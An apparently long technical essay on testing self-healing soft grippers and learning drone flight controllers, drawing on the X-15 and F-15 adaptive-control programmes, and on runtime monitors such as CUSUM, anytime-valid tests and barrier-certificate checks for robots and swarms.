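A movement test is also weak evidence that a healed robot will last as long as it did before. In *Development of Self‐Healing Composite Hydrogel Based on Gelatin and Glycerol*, researchers stretched twenty soft strain sensors 50 times, and all of them survived. The researchers then cut the sensors through, let them heal for 24 hours and repeated the test. This time only fifteen survived. The healed sensors had more than three times their former electrical resistance, and it rose further with every stretch.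 A gripper using such a sensor would get wrong readings of its finger's shape until someone recalibrated the sensor. In the model in *A geometrically inspired constitutive framework for damage and intrinsic self-healing of elastomers* (2025), an elastomer recovers more stiffness and toughness the longer it rests. Two fingers with identical cuts can therefore differ in condition if they rest for different times before returning to work.

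A tester should treat a healed finger as a new part of a different type. It needs its own pressure and curvature test, leak test and series of grasps. The tester cannot apply the old finger's life-cycle results to it until somebody has cycled healed fingers to failure. In a warehouse, fitting a spare will often be simpler than running these tests. A small puncture may close before anyone notices it, in which case the operator will not know that the finger has changed.

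### What simulation can replace

Engineers usually simulate soft bodies with the finite element method, which divides the body into small blocks and calculates how each one deforms. This works well for a new finger. The model by Libby and colleagues closely matched a new actuator up to a bend of 167 degrees. They attribute much of the model's accuracy to a description of the silicone based on stretch tests up to 800%, and warn that such a description can fail completely outside the range of the test data.

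Simulation is most useful for choosing between designs before anyone makes a mould. *How Does the Inner Geometry of Soft Actuators Modulate the Dynamic* (2023) compared how much stress six chamber shapes put on the silicone at the same bending angle. For several shapes, larger chambers meant more stress in the surrounding walls. A grocer could use such a comparison to rule out the worst designs and avoid many life-cycle tests. Simulation can also predict how pressure affects deflection and grip force. *Integrating a Soft Pneumatic Gripper in a Robotic System* did this for a gripper for raw oysters, then checked the results by experiment.

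Ageing is much harder to simulate, because the model needs measurements of how the material fails. *The mechanics of the Less In More Out artificial heart* (2025) estimates the lifetime of a soft artificial heart from simulated strain, but the estimate is valid only near the seams. A simulated finger also lacks the air bubbles and misaligned fabric that make real ones differ, unless someone adds them.

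*Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (Stölzle, Pagliarani and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating simulated results as uncertain estimates and building prototypes where they would reduce the uncertainty most. For the gripper, simulation could replace most physical tests of rejected designs and some unit tests of minor variants. Engineers still need real fingers for life-cycle tests of the chosen design and real groceries for its grasp tests. Once they have measured on a rig how much the silicone softens with use, they can put the softer material into the model and predict how a worn finger will press on an egg. They can then check a few of those predictions on fingers of that age.

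## Testing a drone whose flight controller learns

What a drone learns in flight depends on the places and winds it flies in, and on the order in which it encounters them. A tester therefore has to examine both the controller and the procedure that changes it. NASA faced this problem with two piloted aircraft long before small drones could learn.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none in thin air, so no single controller setting suited a whole flight. Engineers fitted one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly it reacted to errors. Too low a gain makes an aircraft respond sluggishly, and too high a gain makes it overcorrect and oscillate. According to NASA's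 *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised each gain until the system was almost unstable. It measured the small oscillation that appears at that point and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

The aircraft then responded in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. But NASA found that the pilot's commands and stray inputs lowered the gains at the wrong times. At other times a gain rose past the critical value, and the aircraft's motions grew because of mechanical and electrical limits in the control system.

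Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 while piloting this aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental wing-tip probe began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces rapidly from one limit to the other. The aircraft began to break up after another 17 seconds.

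Accounts of the cause differ. A photo caption, Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that attributes the accident to the adaptive controller. Barshi and colleagues trace it to the probe, which nobody had tested for flight conditions, and to ground controllers who kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. They still say the MH-96's oscillation caused the break-up, so the self-adjusting gains probably made the emergency fatal even though they did not start it. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the break-up by switching the system off.

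A tester can learn as much from the 64 earlier flights as from the last one. If the risk had been the same on every flight, 64 safe flights would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below 4.6% per flight. But none of those flights had used the probe at high altitude. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, though few such vehicles have carried people.

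### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006, NASA let neural networks learn in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. Three networks corrected the commands for roll, pitch and yaw, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Each adjusted its weights to make the aircraft respond like a reference model with good handling. The team simulated damage during flight by freezing the left half of the horizontal tail or by falsifying the feedback to the canards, the small wings at the front.

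The networks ran on a single computer without a backup, so the team capped their weights and set a dead zone, a range of small errors from which the networks did not learn. A "floating limiter" also checked their output. The output could move freely within a narrow window, which could drift slowly to allow a large, gradual correction. If the output stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the system disconnected the research controller. This never happened in normal flying, but it happened a few times when the pilots flew aggressively.

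The team first flew the controller with learning off, then with learning on and no fault, and then with faults of increasing severity. The ratings below describe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of step and reinforce each other. A rating of 1 means no oscillation, and higher ratings mean worse oscillation.

| Simulated fault and task | Pilot A, learning off → on | Pilot B, learning off → on |
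|---|---|---|
| False canard feedback, formation flight | 4 → 1 | 3 → 3 when changing position, 1 when holding it |
| Tail frozen at its normal setting, formation flight | 3 → 4, later 3 | 4 → 2 in pitch, 4 sideways |
| Tail frozen 2° from that setting, formation flight | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 in pitch, 5 sideways |
| Tail frozen 4° from that setting, formation flight | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Tail frozen at its normal setting, tracking a jet in a tight turn | 2 → 3 | 2 → 5 in pitch, 2 → 1 sideways |

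Learning helped with the canard fault. With the frozen tail, Bomben and colleagues concluded that learning reduced some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll but made pitch oscillation much more likely. On a drone, the software that commands it towards the next point on its path has a role similar to the pilot's, so the tester should check that the learned corrections do not interact with those commands to cause oscillation.

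The ratings are also weak evidence for the networks' benefits. Pilot A flew the aircraft with a frozen tail and no learning on two consecutive flights. On a handling scale where 1 is best, he rated it 6 for moving into position on the first flight and 3 on the second. The pilots were adapting too. They flew each fault first without the networks and then with them, so practice would have made the networks look better than they were. With a drone, the tester can avoid a similar bias by resetting the weights before each comparison.

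Bomben and colleagues also report that the networks needed a lot of tuning to work across the range of flight conditions. They say this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes later improvements to the method.

### How much of the controller changes

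The X-15 used adaptive control, in which the engineer writes the control formula and the system adjusts a few numbers in it, such as gains. The tester can check how the aircraft flies at each end of a gain's range, and also has to check how the gain moves between them. A second design uses a frozen network, which doesn't learn in flight, so the drone flies with the same controller that the tester examined. The tester has to find out how much damage the drone can tolerate without relearning.

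A third design combines the two by training a network and updating only a small part of it in flight. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a network trained on 12 minutes of flight data to represent the structure that air forces in different winds have in common. In flight, the drone changes only the weights that combine the network's fixed features, as in the earlier formula for a learned correction. In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path much more closely than it did with leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers.

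### Training for a drone that does not match its model

A frozen controller has to cope with the sim-to-real gap and with any later change in the drone. Many engineers prepare it by varying the simulated drone's properties during training, a method called domain randomisation. *AirDreamer* (2026), for example, varies mass, inertia, thrust, drag and how fast the motors speed up and slow down, mostly by multiplying the normal value by a random factor.

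*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle* (Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, 2022), a University of Bristol study, compared this method with two others. The team trained controllers for the pitch of a small winged drone and tested them in a wind tunnel. The controller trained on simple linear equations was prone to errors caused by differences between simulation and reality. The other two, one trained on a detailed model and one on randomised dynamics, transferred successfully. The team then changed the drone by increasing its inertia, extending the elevator (the tail surface that controls pitch) and offsetting the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll). The controller trained on the detailed model could not handle these changes, but the one trained with randomisation maintained its performance.

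For a drone whose parts will wear or whose load will change, the altered configurations are the more important test, because a controller trained on an accurate model of one drone may depend on details that later change. The study covered only pitch, but a flying drone also has to turn, climb and hold its position. A tester should increase each alteration until the controller fails, because a single successful trial does not show how much more change the controller can tolerate.

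Randomisation helps only if it varies the right properties widely enough. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) found in outdoor tests that the delay between a command and the movement of the control surface had a large effect on whether the controller transferred from simulation to the real drone. The researchers varied aerodynamic values more widely when they came from uncertain calculations than when they were measured in a wind tunnel.

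*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a simulation study, found that a more realistic wind model made little difference to robustness. Training with simple gusts was enough, provided it covered every wind speed and level of turbulence the drone would meet. The study attributes the remaining gap between simulation and real flight to the model of the vehicle, including its motors, propellers and sensor delays. Very small drones are an exception. A strong wind approaches their top speed, so the study does not recommend relying on a fixed controller transferred straight from simulation.

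### What a stability proof assumes

A designer of a learning controller may offer a mathematical proof that learning cannot make the drone unstable. Suppose that a drone of mass *m* has to hold its height with a parcel of unknown weight. Let *s* be its vertical speed error. The controller pushes back with a force *ks* and also subtracts its estimate of the parcel's weight. If the estimate is wrong by *e*, and the controller corrects it at a rate γ*s*, then

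$$m\dot s = -ks - e, \qquad \dot e = \gamma s$$

The proof combines the two errors into one quantity, which behaves like stored energy:

$$V = \tfrac12 m s^2 + \frac{e^2}{2\gamma}, \qquad \dot V = -ks^2 - se + es = -ks^2 \le 0$$

*V* can never increase, so neither error can grow without limit, and in this example both shrink toward zero. The proof holds for every positive learning rate γ.

But it assumes that the motors respond instantly. If their force follows the command with a lag τ, the system is stable only when

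$$\gamma < \frac{k}{\tau}$$

Suppose *k* = 2 kg/s and τ = 0.05 s. The learning rate must then stay below 40 kg/s². If worn motors take twice as long to respond, the limit drops to 20 kg/s². A drone that learns at a rate of 30 kg/s² would pass its tests when new and oscillate later, although its software had not changed. The tester should therefore measure the lag on the real drone, including with a low battery, and keep the learning rate below the limit by some margin.

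The proof also assumes that the parcel's weight stays constant and that the sensor readings are correct. If the controller has several learned weights, noise can slowly shift those that have little effect in calm flight, and the shifted weights may then affect the next hard manoeuvre. The caps and dead zones on the F-15 limited this drift.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 crash by removing 80% of the effectiveness of one control surface. The simulated MH-96 controller lost control, but a modern "provably correct" controller recovered. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, but a simulation of one fault cannot support that conclusion. Their model also ignored the dynamics of the rate sensors and did not reproduce the real aircraft's recovery from the spin.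 Their design accounts for the limits of the control surfaces, but it assumes that the designer knows those limits and that a linear model fits the aircraft near each chosen flight condition.

Neural-Fly has a proof of stability, which also provides robustness guarantees. The drone's performance still depends on how well the controller's fixed features fit the disturbance.

### Testing the procedure that changes the controller

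If learning can change only a few weights, the tester can set them to their extremes by hand and fly the drone in simulation with learning off. A hundred weights with separate limits have far too many combinations of extremes to try. But if one limit applies to the sum of their absolute values, there are only 200, because at each extreme one weight, either positive or negative, uses up the whole limit. The largest correction always occurs at one of these 200 extremes, but the drone may fly worst at other settings, so the tester should also try random settings within the limit.

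The tester can check how fast the controller learns by adding a known weight in flight and measuring how far the drone sinks, how long it takes to recover and whether it overshoots. The tester should repeat the test at several learning rates above the planned one to find the rate at which oscillation starts.

The same gust can have different effects depending on what the drone did before it. In the F-15 tests with one fault, pilot A noticed a marked improvement after about 30 seconds, when the controller's weights also changed significantly. A test in the first half minute would have given a different result from one a minute later. A short period of training before the task improved his rating for one tail position and worsened it for another. Testers should therefore expose the drone to the same gust after a calm hover, after fast turns and at the end of a long delivery.

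Misleading data can also make learning go wrong. Bomben and colleagues warn that ordinary errors during abrupt manoeuvres tend to push the weights towards high gains, which can cause oscillation. The tester should fly abrupt manoeuvres in still air and check that the drone does not learn to overreact. Freezing a sensor reading or adding a false offset will show whether the drone adapts to a sensor fault as if it were wind. The tester also has to switch learning off during turns and gusts, since a fallback controller may have to take over at such moments.

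### From simulation to restricted flight

A fast simulator can run many flights, but testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Eight conditions, such as wind speed, payload and motor lag, with five values each, give 390,625 combinations, before counting differences in what the drone learned earlier. Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If dangerous cases make up one ten-thousandth of the range, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

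A search program looks for them more directly:

1. It runs a random set of flights and scores each by how close the drone came to an obstacle or to losing control.
2. It keeps the worst flights, changes their conditions slightly and runs the new versions, over and over.
3. The tester reruns the most dangerous cases in a detailed simulator, with realistic motors, sensors and delays.
4. The tester tries the cases that are still dangerous on real hardware, if this can be done safely.

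For a learning drone, the search should also vary what happens in the minutes before the gust, because that determines the controller's weights when the gust hits. The tester should also use the detailed simulator to rerun some flights that seemed safe in the fast one, which may miss failures that depend on delays. Because the search favors bad cases, it cannot estimate how often the drone will fail. That estimate requires random flights under the conditions expected in service.

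The tester also needs to be able to repeat a failure. Many simulators use game engines, which seldom give identical results from identical starting conditions (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2022, *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*). The tester should therefore record the full course of each dangerous flight and repeat it several times.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real flight computer controls a simulated drone, sometimes with real motors attached. The X-15 team had already tried its concept in computer studies and on a jet, but new problems appeared when it connected the actual controller to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's control system, whose mechanical linkages had much more lost motion than the jet's. With a drone, this stage can show whether learning updates arrive late when the computer is busy. The tester should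 also disturb the power supply and run every payload device, given the trouble the faulty probe caused on the X-15.

Testers then fly the real drone in a wind tunnel, where they can repeat the same wind, so they can compare flights with learning on and off, or with a new and a damaged propeller, without waiting for suitable weather.

The first free flights should take place away from people, with limits on speed and height. The F-15 team's test order also suits a drone. The team flew first with learning off, then with learning on and no fault, then with small faults before large ones. It planned only manoeuvres with predicted structural loads below 70% of the design limit, but loads on the ailerons reached 84%, so the margin was necessary. The X-15 accident is a reason to write down before a flight which readings will end it, and to make someone on the ground responsible for ending it.

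Test flights alone cannot establish a low accident rate. To show with 95% confidence that the drone loses control on fewer than one flight in a thousand, a tester would need 2,995 flights without a loss of control. A change to the learning procedure could make earlier flights irrelevant, so the engineers should settle it before counting flights.

### Learning flights in 2025 and 2026

Recent flight experiments show that real drones can adapt usefully, but some designs are easier to test than others. A tester can examine the range of each number that the 2025 method adjusts to retune a flight controller to new wind. The 2026 drone that adjusts 100 weights is harder to test thoroughly, but testers can compare its recovery time under extra load across speeds, batteries and payloads.

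The drone that Ren and colleagues flew in 2026 has a controller that changes as a whole, so a proof for a few adjustable weights does not cover it. But a tester can check the rule that lets the drone speed up only when it follows its course closely. The tester could feed the computer position data that make the tracking look better than it is and see whether the drone speeds up when it should not. Such errors would be more dangerous outdoors, where positioning is less accurate than motion capture.

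## Detecting a change of function in operation

Operators use a runtime monitor to detect when a robot's function changes after release. The monitor is a component that observes the robot in service and signals when a stated property fails or is about to fail. Someone has to choose what it measures, set a baseline and an alarm threshold, and decide who receives the alarm.

### From measurement to alarm

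The best quantity to measure is the one named in the requirement, such as the share of groceries that the gripper drops. But the true outcome is often discovered too late, as when a customer finds a bruised strawberry a day after the gripper picked it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that engineers then monitor changes in a learned component's inputs or outputs instead.

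The review distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and results changes. Data drift occurs if customers start ordering more strawberries, and concept drift occurs if the gripper's silicone softens and a pressure that used to hold a strawberry now crushes it. A monitor that checks only the camera images would miss the concept drift, because the strawberries look the same as before.

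The baseline is the normal value of the measured quantity. The operator should record it after the fingers have softened in their first uses, or the monitor will report ordinary softening as a change. Estimating a baseline drop rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 grasps, or about 16 hours at 30 seconds per grasp.

A single baseline for all items can hide a fault. Suppose the gripper drops 2% of sponges and 8% of strawberries, and picks equal numbers of each, so its overall drop rate is 5%. If its drop rate for strawberries later doubles to 16%, but four out of five items are now sponges, the overall rate falls to 4.8% and the gripper seems to have improved. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a component's operating conditions into situations and keeps a separate failure estimate for each. Each estimate is then based on less data,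 so detection takes longer. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant, which is not true of an ageing finger.

An alarm has to go to a person or program that can act on it in time. A technician can replace a robot's worn finger at the end of a shift, but an oscillating drone may crash within seconds, so its alarm has to go to software that can switch to a fallback controller. An alarm from *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for general-purpose robot controllers, either ends the task or brings in a person to take over.

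### Rules, inputs, outputs and assumptions

The simplest monitors check a stated rule, such as the cloakroom robots' speed limit of 0.25 m/s whenever a guest is within 3 metres. Such a check detects a breach only after it has happened, so some monitors predict breaches. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for test pilots, who have to break off a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. It predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and classifies that state by its similarity to simulated safe and unsafe cases. A method called conformal prediction then uses example flights to set a threshold with a known error rate. The team tested the monitor on a flight model, not a real aircraft.

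Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. One method trains a network to compress camera images and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the list of measurements, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. A tilt of 20 degrees may be normal for a drone at 7 m/s but very unusual in a hover. *D* is therefore large when the drone hovers at that tilt, even if it often hovers and often tilts that far.

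Unfamiliar input is at best a rough sign of error, according to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. A learned model may handle a new kind of image well and fail on a familiar one. The team, which works on software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, distinguishes monitors that detect unfamiliar input from two other kinds. One checks whether the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, and the other looks for signs of error in the model's internal activity or output, such as an object that disappears from one image to the next. The output can also be a physical result, like the gripper's drop count.

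Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each learned component report "unknown" or a degraded status when a condition it relies on, such as sensor quality or response time, no longer holds. The drone that learns the weight of its parcel relies on a short motor lag, which must stay below 67 milliseconds in the earlier example with a learning rate of 30 kg/s². A monitor that measures the lag can raise an alarm at 60 milliseconds, whereas a monitor of the flight path would detect nothing until the drone began to oscillate.

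### The cumulative sum

Even a gripper that is working properly sometimes drops several items in quick succession. An operator who stops a gripper after every such cluster will stop good ones, but waiting for the monthly average reveals a fault too late. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence of a fault from one grasp to the next.

Suppose that a healthy gripper drops 5% of items and the operator wants to know when the rate reaches 10%. After each grasp, the monitor compares how likely the result is at the two rates and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

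$$\text{drop: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = +0.693 \qquad \text{success: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054$$

It adds this number, ℓₙ, to a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good work does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The monitor raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 7. Starting from zero, this takes at least 11 drops.

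While the gripper is healthy, the sum falls by an average of 0.017 per grasp and keeps returning to zero. At a drop rate of 10%, it rises by an average of 0.0207 per grasp, so it reaches 7 after about 340 grasps, or nearly three hours. In that time the gripper drops about 34 items, compared with 17 for a healthy gripper.

A general theorem guarantees an average of at least *e*⁷ ≈ 1,100 grasps between false alarms. For this gripper, a closer approximation gives about 80,000 grasps, or four weeks of nonstop work. It also lowers the estimated average detection time to about 300 grasps, because the floor cuts off the dips in the sum. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold.

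| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false alarms (grasps) | Approximate true average (grasps) | Grasps to detect a rise to 10%, without the effect of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1,300 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 11,000 | 240 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 80,000 | 340 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 610,000 | 440 |

Raising the threshold by two adds about 100 grasps to the detection time and makes false alarms at least seven times rarer. The right threshold depends on the number of grippers. With 100 healthy grippers, a threshold of 3 produces a false alarm about every six minutes, and a threshold of 7 produces one about every seven hours. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), on monitoring learned robot controllers, addresses the same trade-off with a number that the designer sets to weight early detection against reliable detection.

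This CUSUM is tuned to a drop rate of 10%. If the rate jumps to 20%, the alarm comes after about 70 grasps. But below a rate of about 7.2% the sum still falls on average, so a rise to 7% takes roughly 1,800 grasps to detect. If the baseline is wrong and the healthy gripper really drops 6% of items, false alarms come about every 12,000 grasps instead of every 80,000.

### Looking again and again

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. If an operator tests a fresh batch of grasps every hour, a healthy gripper has a 64% chance of failing at least one of the first 20 tests (1 − 0.95²⁰). Retesting all the data collected so far raises the chance of a false alarm more slowly, but an operator who keeps testing will eventually get one.

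Anytime-valid tests let the operator look after every grasp and stop at any moment. They work like a bet against the claim that the gripper is healthy. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after every drop and multiplies it by 0.947 after every success. These are the same ratios whose logarithms the CUSUM adds up. If the drop rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A fair bet rarely makes anyone rich, and Ville's inequality states how rarely. If *M* is the stake, then

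$$P\left(M \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

If the gripper is healthy and α = 0.05, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the gripper runs and however often anyone checks.

The stake shrinks while the gripper works well, which delays the detection of a later fault. If the gripper drops 10% of items from the start, the stake takes about 145 grasps to reach 20. If the gripper first works normally for 1,000 grasps, the stake takes about 950 more to reach 20 once the drops begin. The CUSUM's floor avoids this delay, but the CUSUM is certain to give a false alarm eventually. As a compromise, the operator can restart the bet at each shift and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm per shift. To spread a total risk of 5% over 100 shifts, the operator would have to wait until the stake reached 2,000 before raising an alarm.

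### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function that gives each state of a system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and, on average, never rises from one step to the next. The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most its starting score. A drone with a starting score of 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving its safe region. Engineers can train a neural network to calculate the score, but the guarantee fails if the real drone moves differently from the one in the training data.

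*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor that bets against the claim that the score never rises on average. If the score changes by δ in one step, the monitor multiplies its stake by 1 + λδ, where λ is the size of the bet. It chooses λ from past steps only, so the stake has no tendency to grow if the certificate is valid. It bets more when the score has recently been rising and nothing when the score has been falling, which preserves the stake during quiet periods. The stake resets to 1 at the start of each run.

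The team first simulated two mathematical systems with valid certificates. It ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the standard threshold, no starting state produced alarms in more than 0.9% of runs. The team then tested two invalid certificates, one that became invalid when a disturbance was added partway through the run and a learned one that was wrong from the start. For these, 82% and 79% of starting states produced alarms in more than 5% of runs. When the monitor instead compared the danger score with its starting value, 18% and 24% of starting states did.

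Cao and colleagues stress that their monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict unsafe behaviour. With a threshold that required stronger evidence early in each run, 47% of runs of the disturbed system produced an alarm, but none left the safe region.

They also simulated a robot arm doing household tasks with six kinds of fault, such as a rotated motion command or a constant push on the hand. The arm left the safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, but in only 19 when every alarm stopped it. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 control steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

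These results depend on a lower threshold early in the run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 runs left the workspace. None of the 30 fault-free runs produced an alarm, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The certificate also used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real arm would have to estimate these from its sensors, and errors in the estimates could cause false alarms or prevent real ones.

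### How many failures monitors catch

Much recent research concerns vision-language-action models, learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the failure detectors in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) add up a score over time and compare the total with a calibrated threshold. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors, all feeding the same cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, on four controllers and two sets of simulated household tasks.

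Each threshold was set from the highest CUSUM values in 50 successful runs. The threshold was the 46th of these values in ascending order, so about 10% of new successful runs should produce a false alarm. Each threshold stayed the same throughout a run because failed runs often last much longer than successful ones. Between 26% and 55% of failed runs outlasted every successful run used for calibration, so there would have been no real data for setting separate thresholds at those late moments.

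SAFE caught the most failures, 68% on average. Rao and colleagues' detector caught 66% and needs no extra training. The controllers produce each movement by refining random noise in several steps, and this detector measures how much the direction of refinement changes, because that direction stays constant when the controller's uncertainty is low. Other detectors were less consistent. With the same type of controller, STAC caught 90% of failures in tabletop tasks but 6% in kitchen tasks. STAC compares overlapping plans, but in the kitchen tasks the controller finished each plan before making the next, so the plans did not overlap.

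A 10% false-alarm rate is high for routine work. If SAFE performed equally well on a gripper that picks 120 items an hour and drops 5% of them, it would give about 11 false alarms an hour and 4 correct ones.

The alarms may also come too late to help. Rao and colleagues' detector raised them well before failed runs ended, but a failed run continues until its time limit, often long after the mistake. In one run, the alarm came several planning steps after a pitcher slipped out of the robot's grip. An alarm can prevent a failure only if it comes before the controller makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck and needs help. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore distinguishes this failure time from the detection time.

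Combining monitors can make detection more reliable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) paired a detector that gave early but less accurate alarms with a more accurate one. Each detector worked well on some tasks, but only the pair was reliable across all of them, including tasks on real robots.

There is less evidence for drones. Khushiyant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, used recordings of 18 real flights by a six-rotor drone, six with intact propellers and twelve with a slightly damaged blade. A CUSUM of vibration data detected the damage on all twelve flights, after 21 seconds on average, but it also raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. Khushiyant attributes the false alarms to the lack of a reset mechanism. Another possible cause is slight variation in vibration between healthy flights. If the drone vibrates more on a healthy flight than it did on the flights used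 for the baseline, the sum can climb steadily, as it would for a gripper whose normal drop rate was 8% instead of 5%.

Khushiyant's own method compares the vibration with models of healthy and damaged flight, then takes a majority vote over the whole flight. It classified all twelve damaged flights and five of the six healthy ones correctly. With so few healthy flights, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. A vote over the whole flight also comes too late for the drone to land early. For shorter stretches of flight, the paper gives contradictory figures. It reports detecting 81% of the slighter damage and 93% of the more serious damage with 5% false alarms, but elsewhere reports 20% false alarms while detecting only 80% of damage.

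### Changes that monitors miss or misread

Some monitors keep updating their baseline to allow for new products or seasons, which can hide a slow fault. Suppose the gripper's drop rate rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 10,000 grasps, and the monitor compares the current rate with the average of the last 1,000. The difference never exceeds about a quarter of a percentage point, so the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm even though the drop rate has doubled. Khushiyant describes a similar problem in drones, where filters that constantly correct their estimate of the drone's state can hide the signs of slight blade damage. The operator should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from the approved gripper, and replace it only after someone has reviewed the evidence.

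A harmful change may also leave the measured quantity unchanged or improve it. Softened fingers, which press harder, may drop fewer strawberries but bruise more. The operator needs a second measurement to detect this, such as the force on a dummy egg. A learning drone that compensates for clipped propellers may still follow its path accurately, but its motor commands will change. In one kitchen task that Rao and colleagues simulated, the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one. Their detector gave no alarm because it measures the controller's uncertainty, which was very low when the controller produced the wrong movement.

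Useful adaptation can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Many of the false alarms that Rao and colleagues examined came from runs in which the robot paused or retried a failed grasp and then completed the task. They argue that the alarms correctly identified a temporary problem, but an operator who had to respond to each one would waste a lot of time.

Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs can also raise unnecessary alarms when a drone learns. Ren and colleagues' drone was still following its course when it reached 7.3 m/s, a speed far outside its earlier experience. Engineers can avoid some of these alarms by comparing the drone with the limits on its permitted changes instead of with its past behaviour. If the requirements cap its speed at 5 m/s, the monitor should raise an alarm above that speed however well the drone flies, but it can ignore a smoother turn at 4 m/s.

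## Finding faulty robots in a swarm

The operator of a swarm has to detect a fault and find out which robot has it, but nobody can see all the robots at once. In the cloakroom specification by Abeywickrama and colleagues, a robot can exchange data with other robots and with the operator's terminal only within 5 metres. Cameras around the room would cover more of the swarm, but the Bristol team's cameras lost track of robots even in a small arena without guests. The robots therefore have to do most of the checking themselves.

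### When one robot holds back the rest

Many researchers expect swarms to cope well with failures because swarms have robots to spare. In *Safety in Numbers* (2006), Winfield and Nembrini objected that researchers often asserted this robustness but less often supported it with experiments or theory. Whether spare robots help depends on how a failed robot affects the others.

Suppose that each of 20 robots works all evening with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. If any 15 are enough to return the jackets, the chance that the swarm copes is

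$$\sum_{i=15}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,20-i} \approx 98.9\%$$

If a single stuck robot holds back all the others, every robot has to work, and the swarm's chance of success falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. Adding robots helps only if a failed robot doesn't hold back the others. Doubling the swarm to 40 robots, of which 30 are needed, raises the chance of success from 98.9% to more than 99.8% in that case, but lowers it from 12.2% to 1.5% if one stuck robot holds back the rest.

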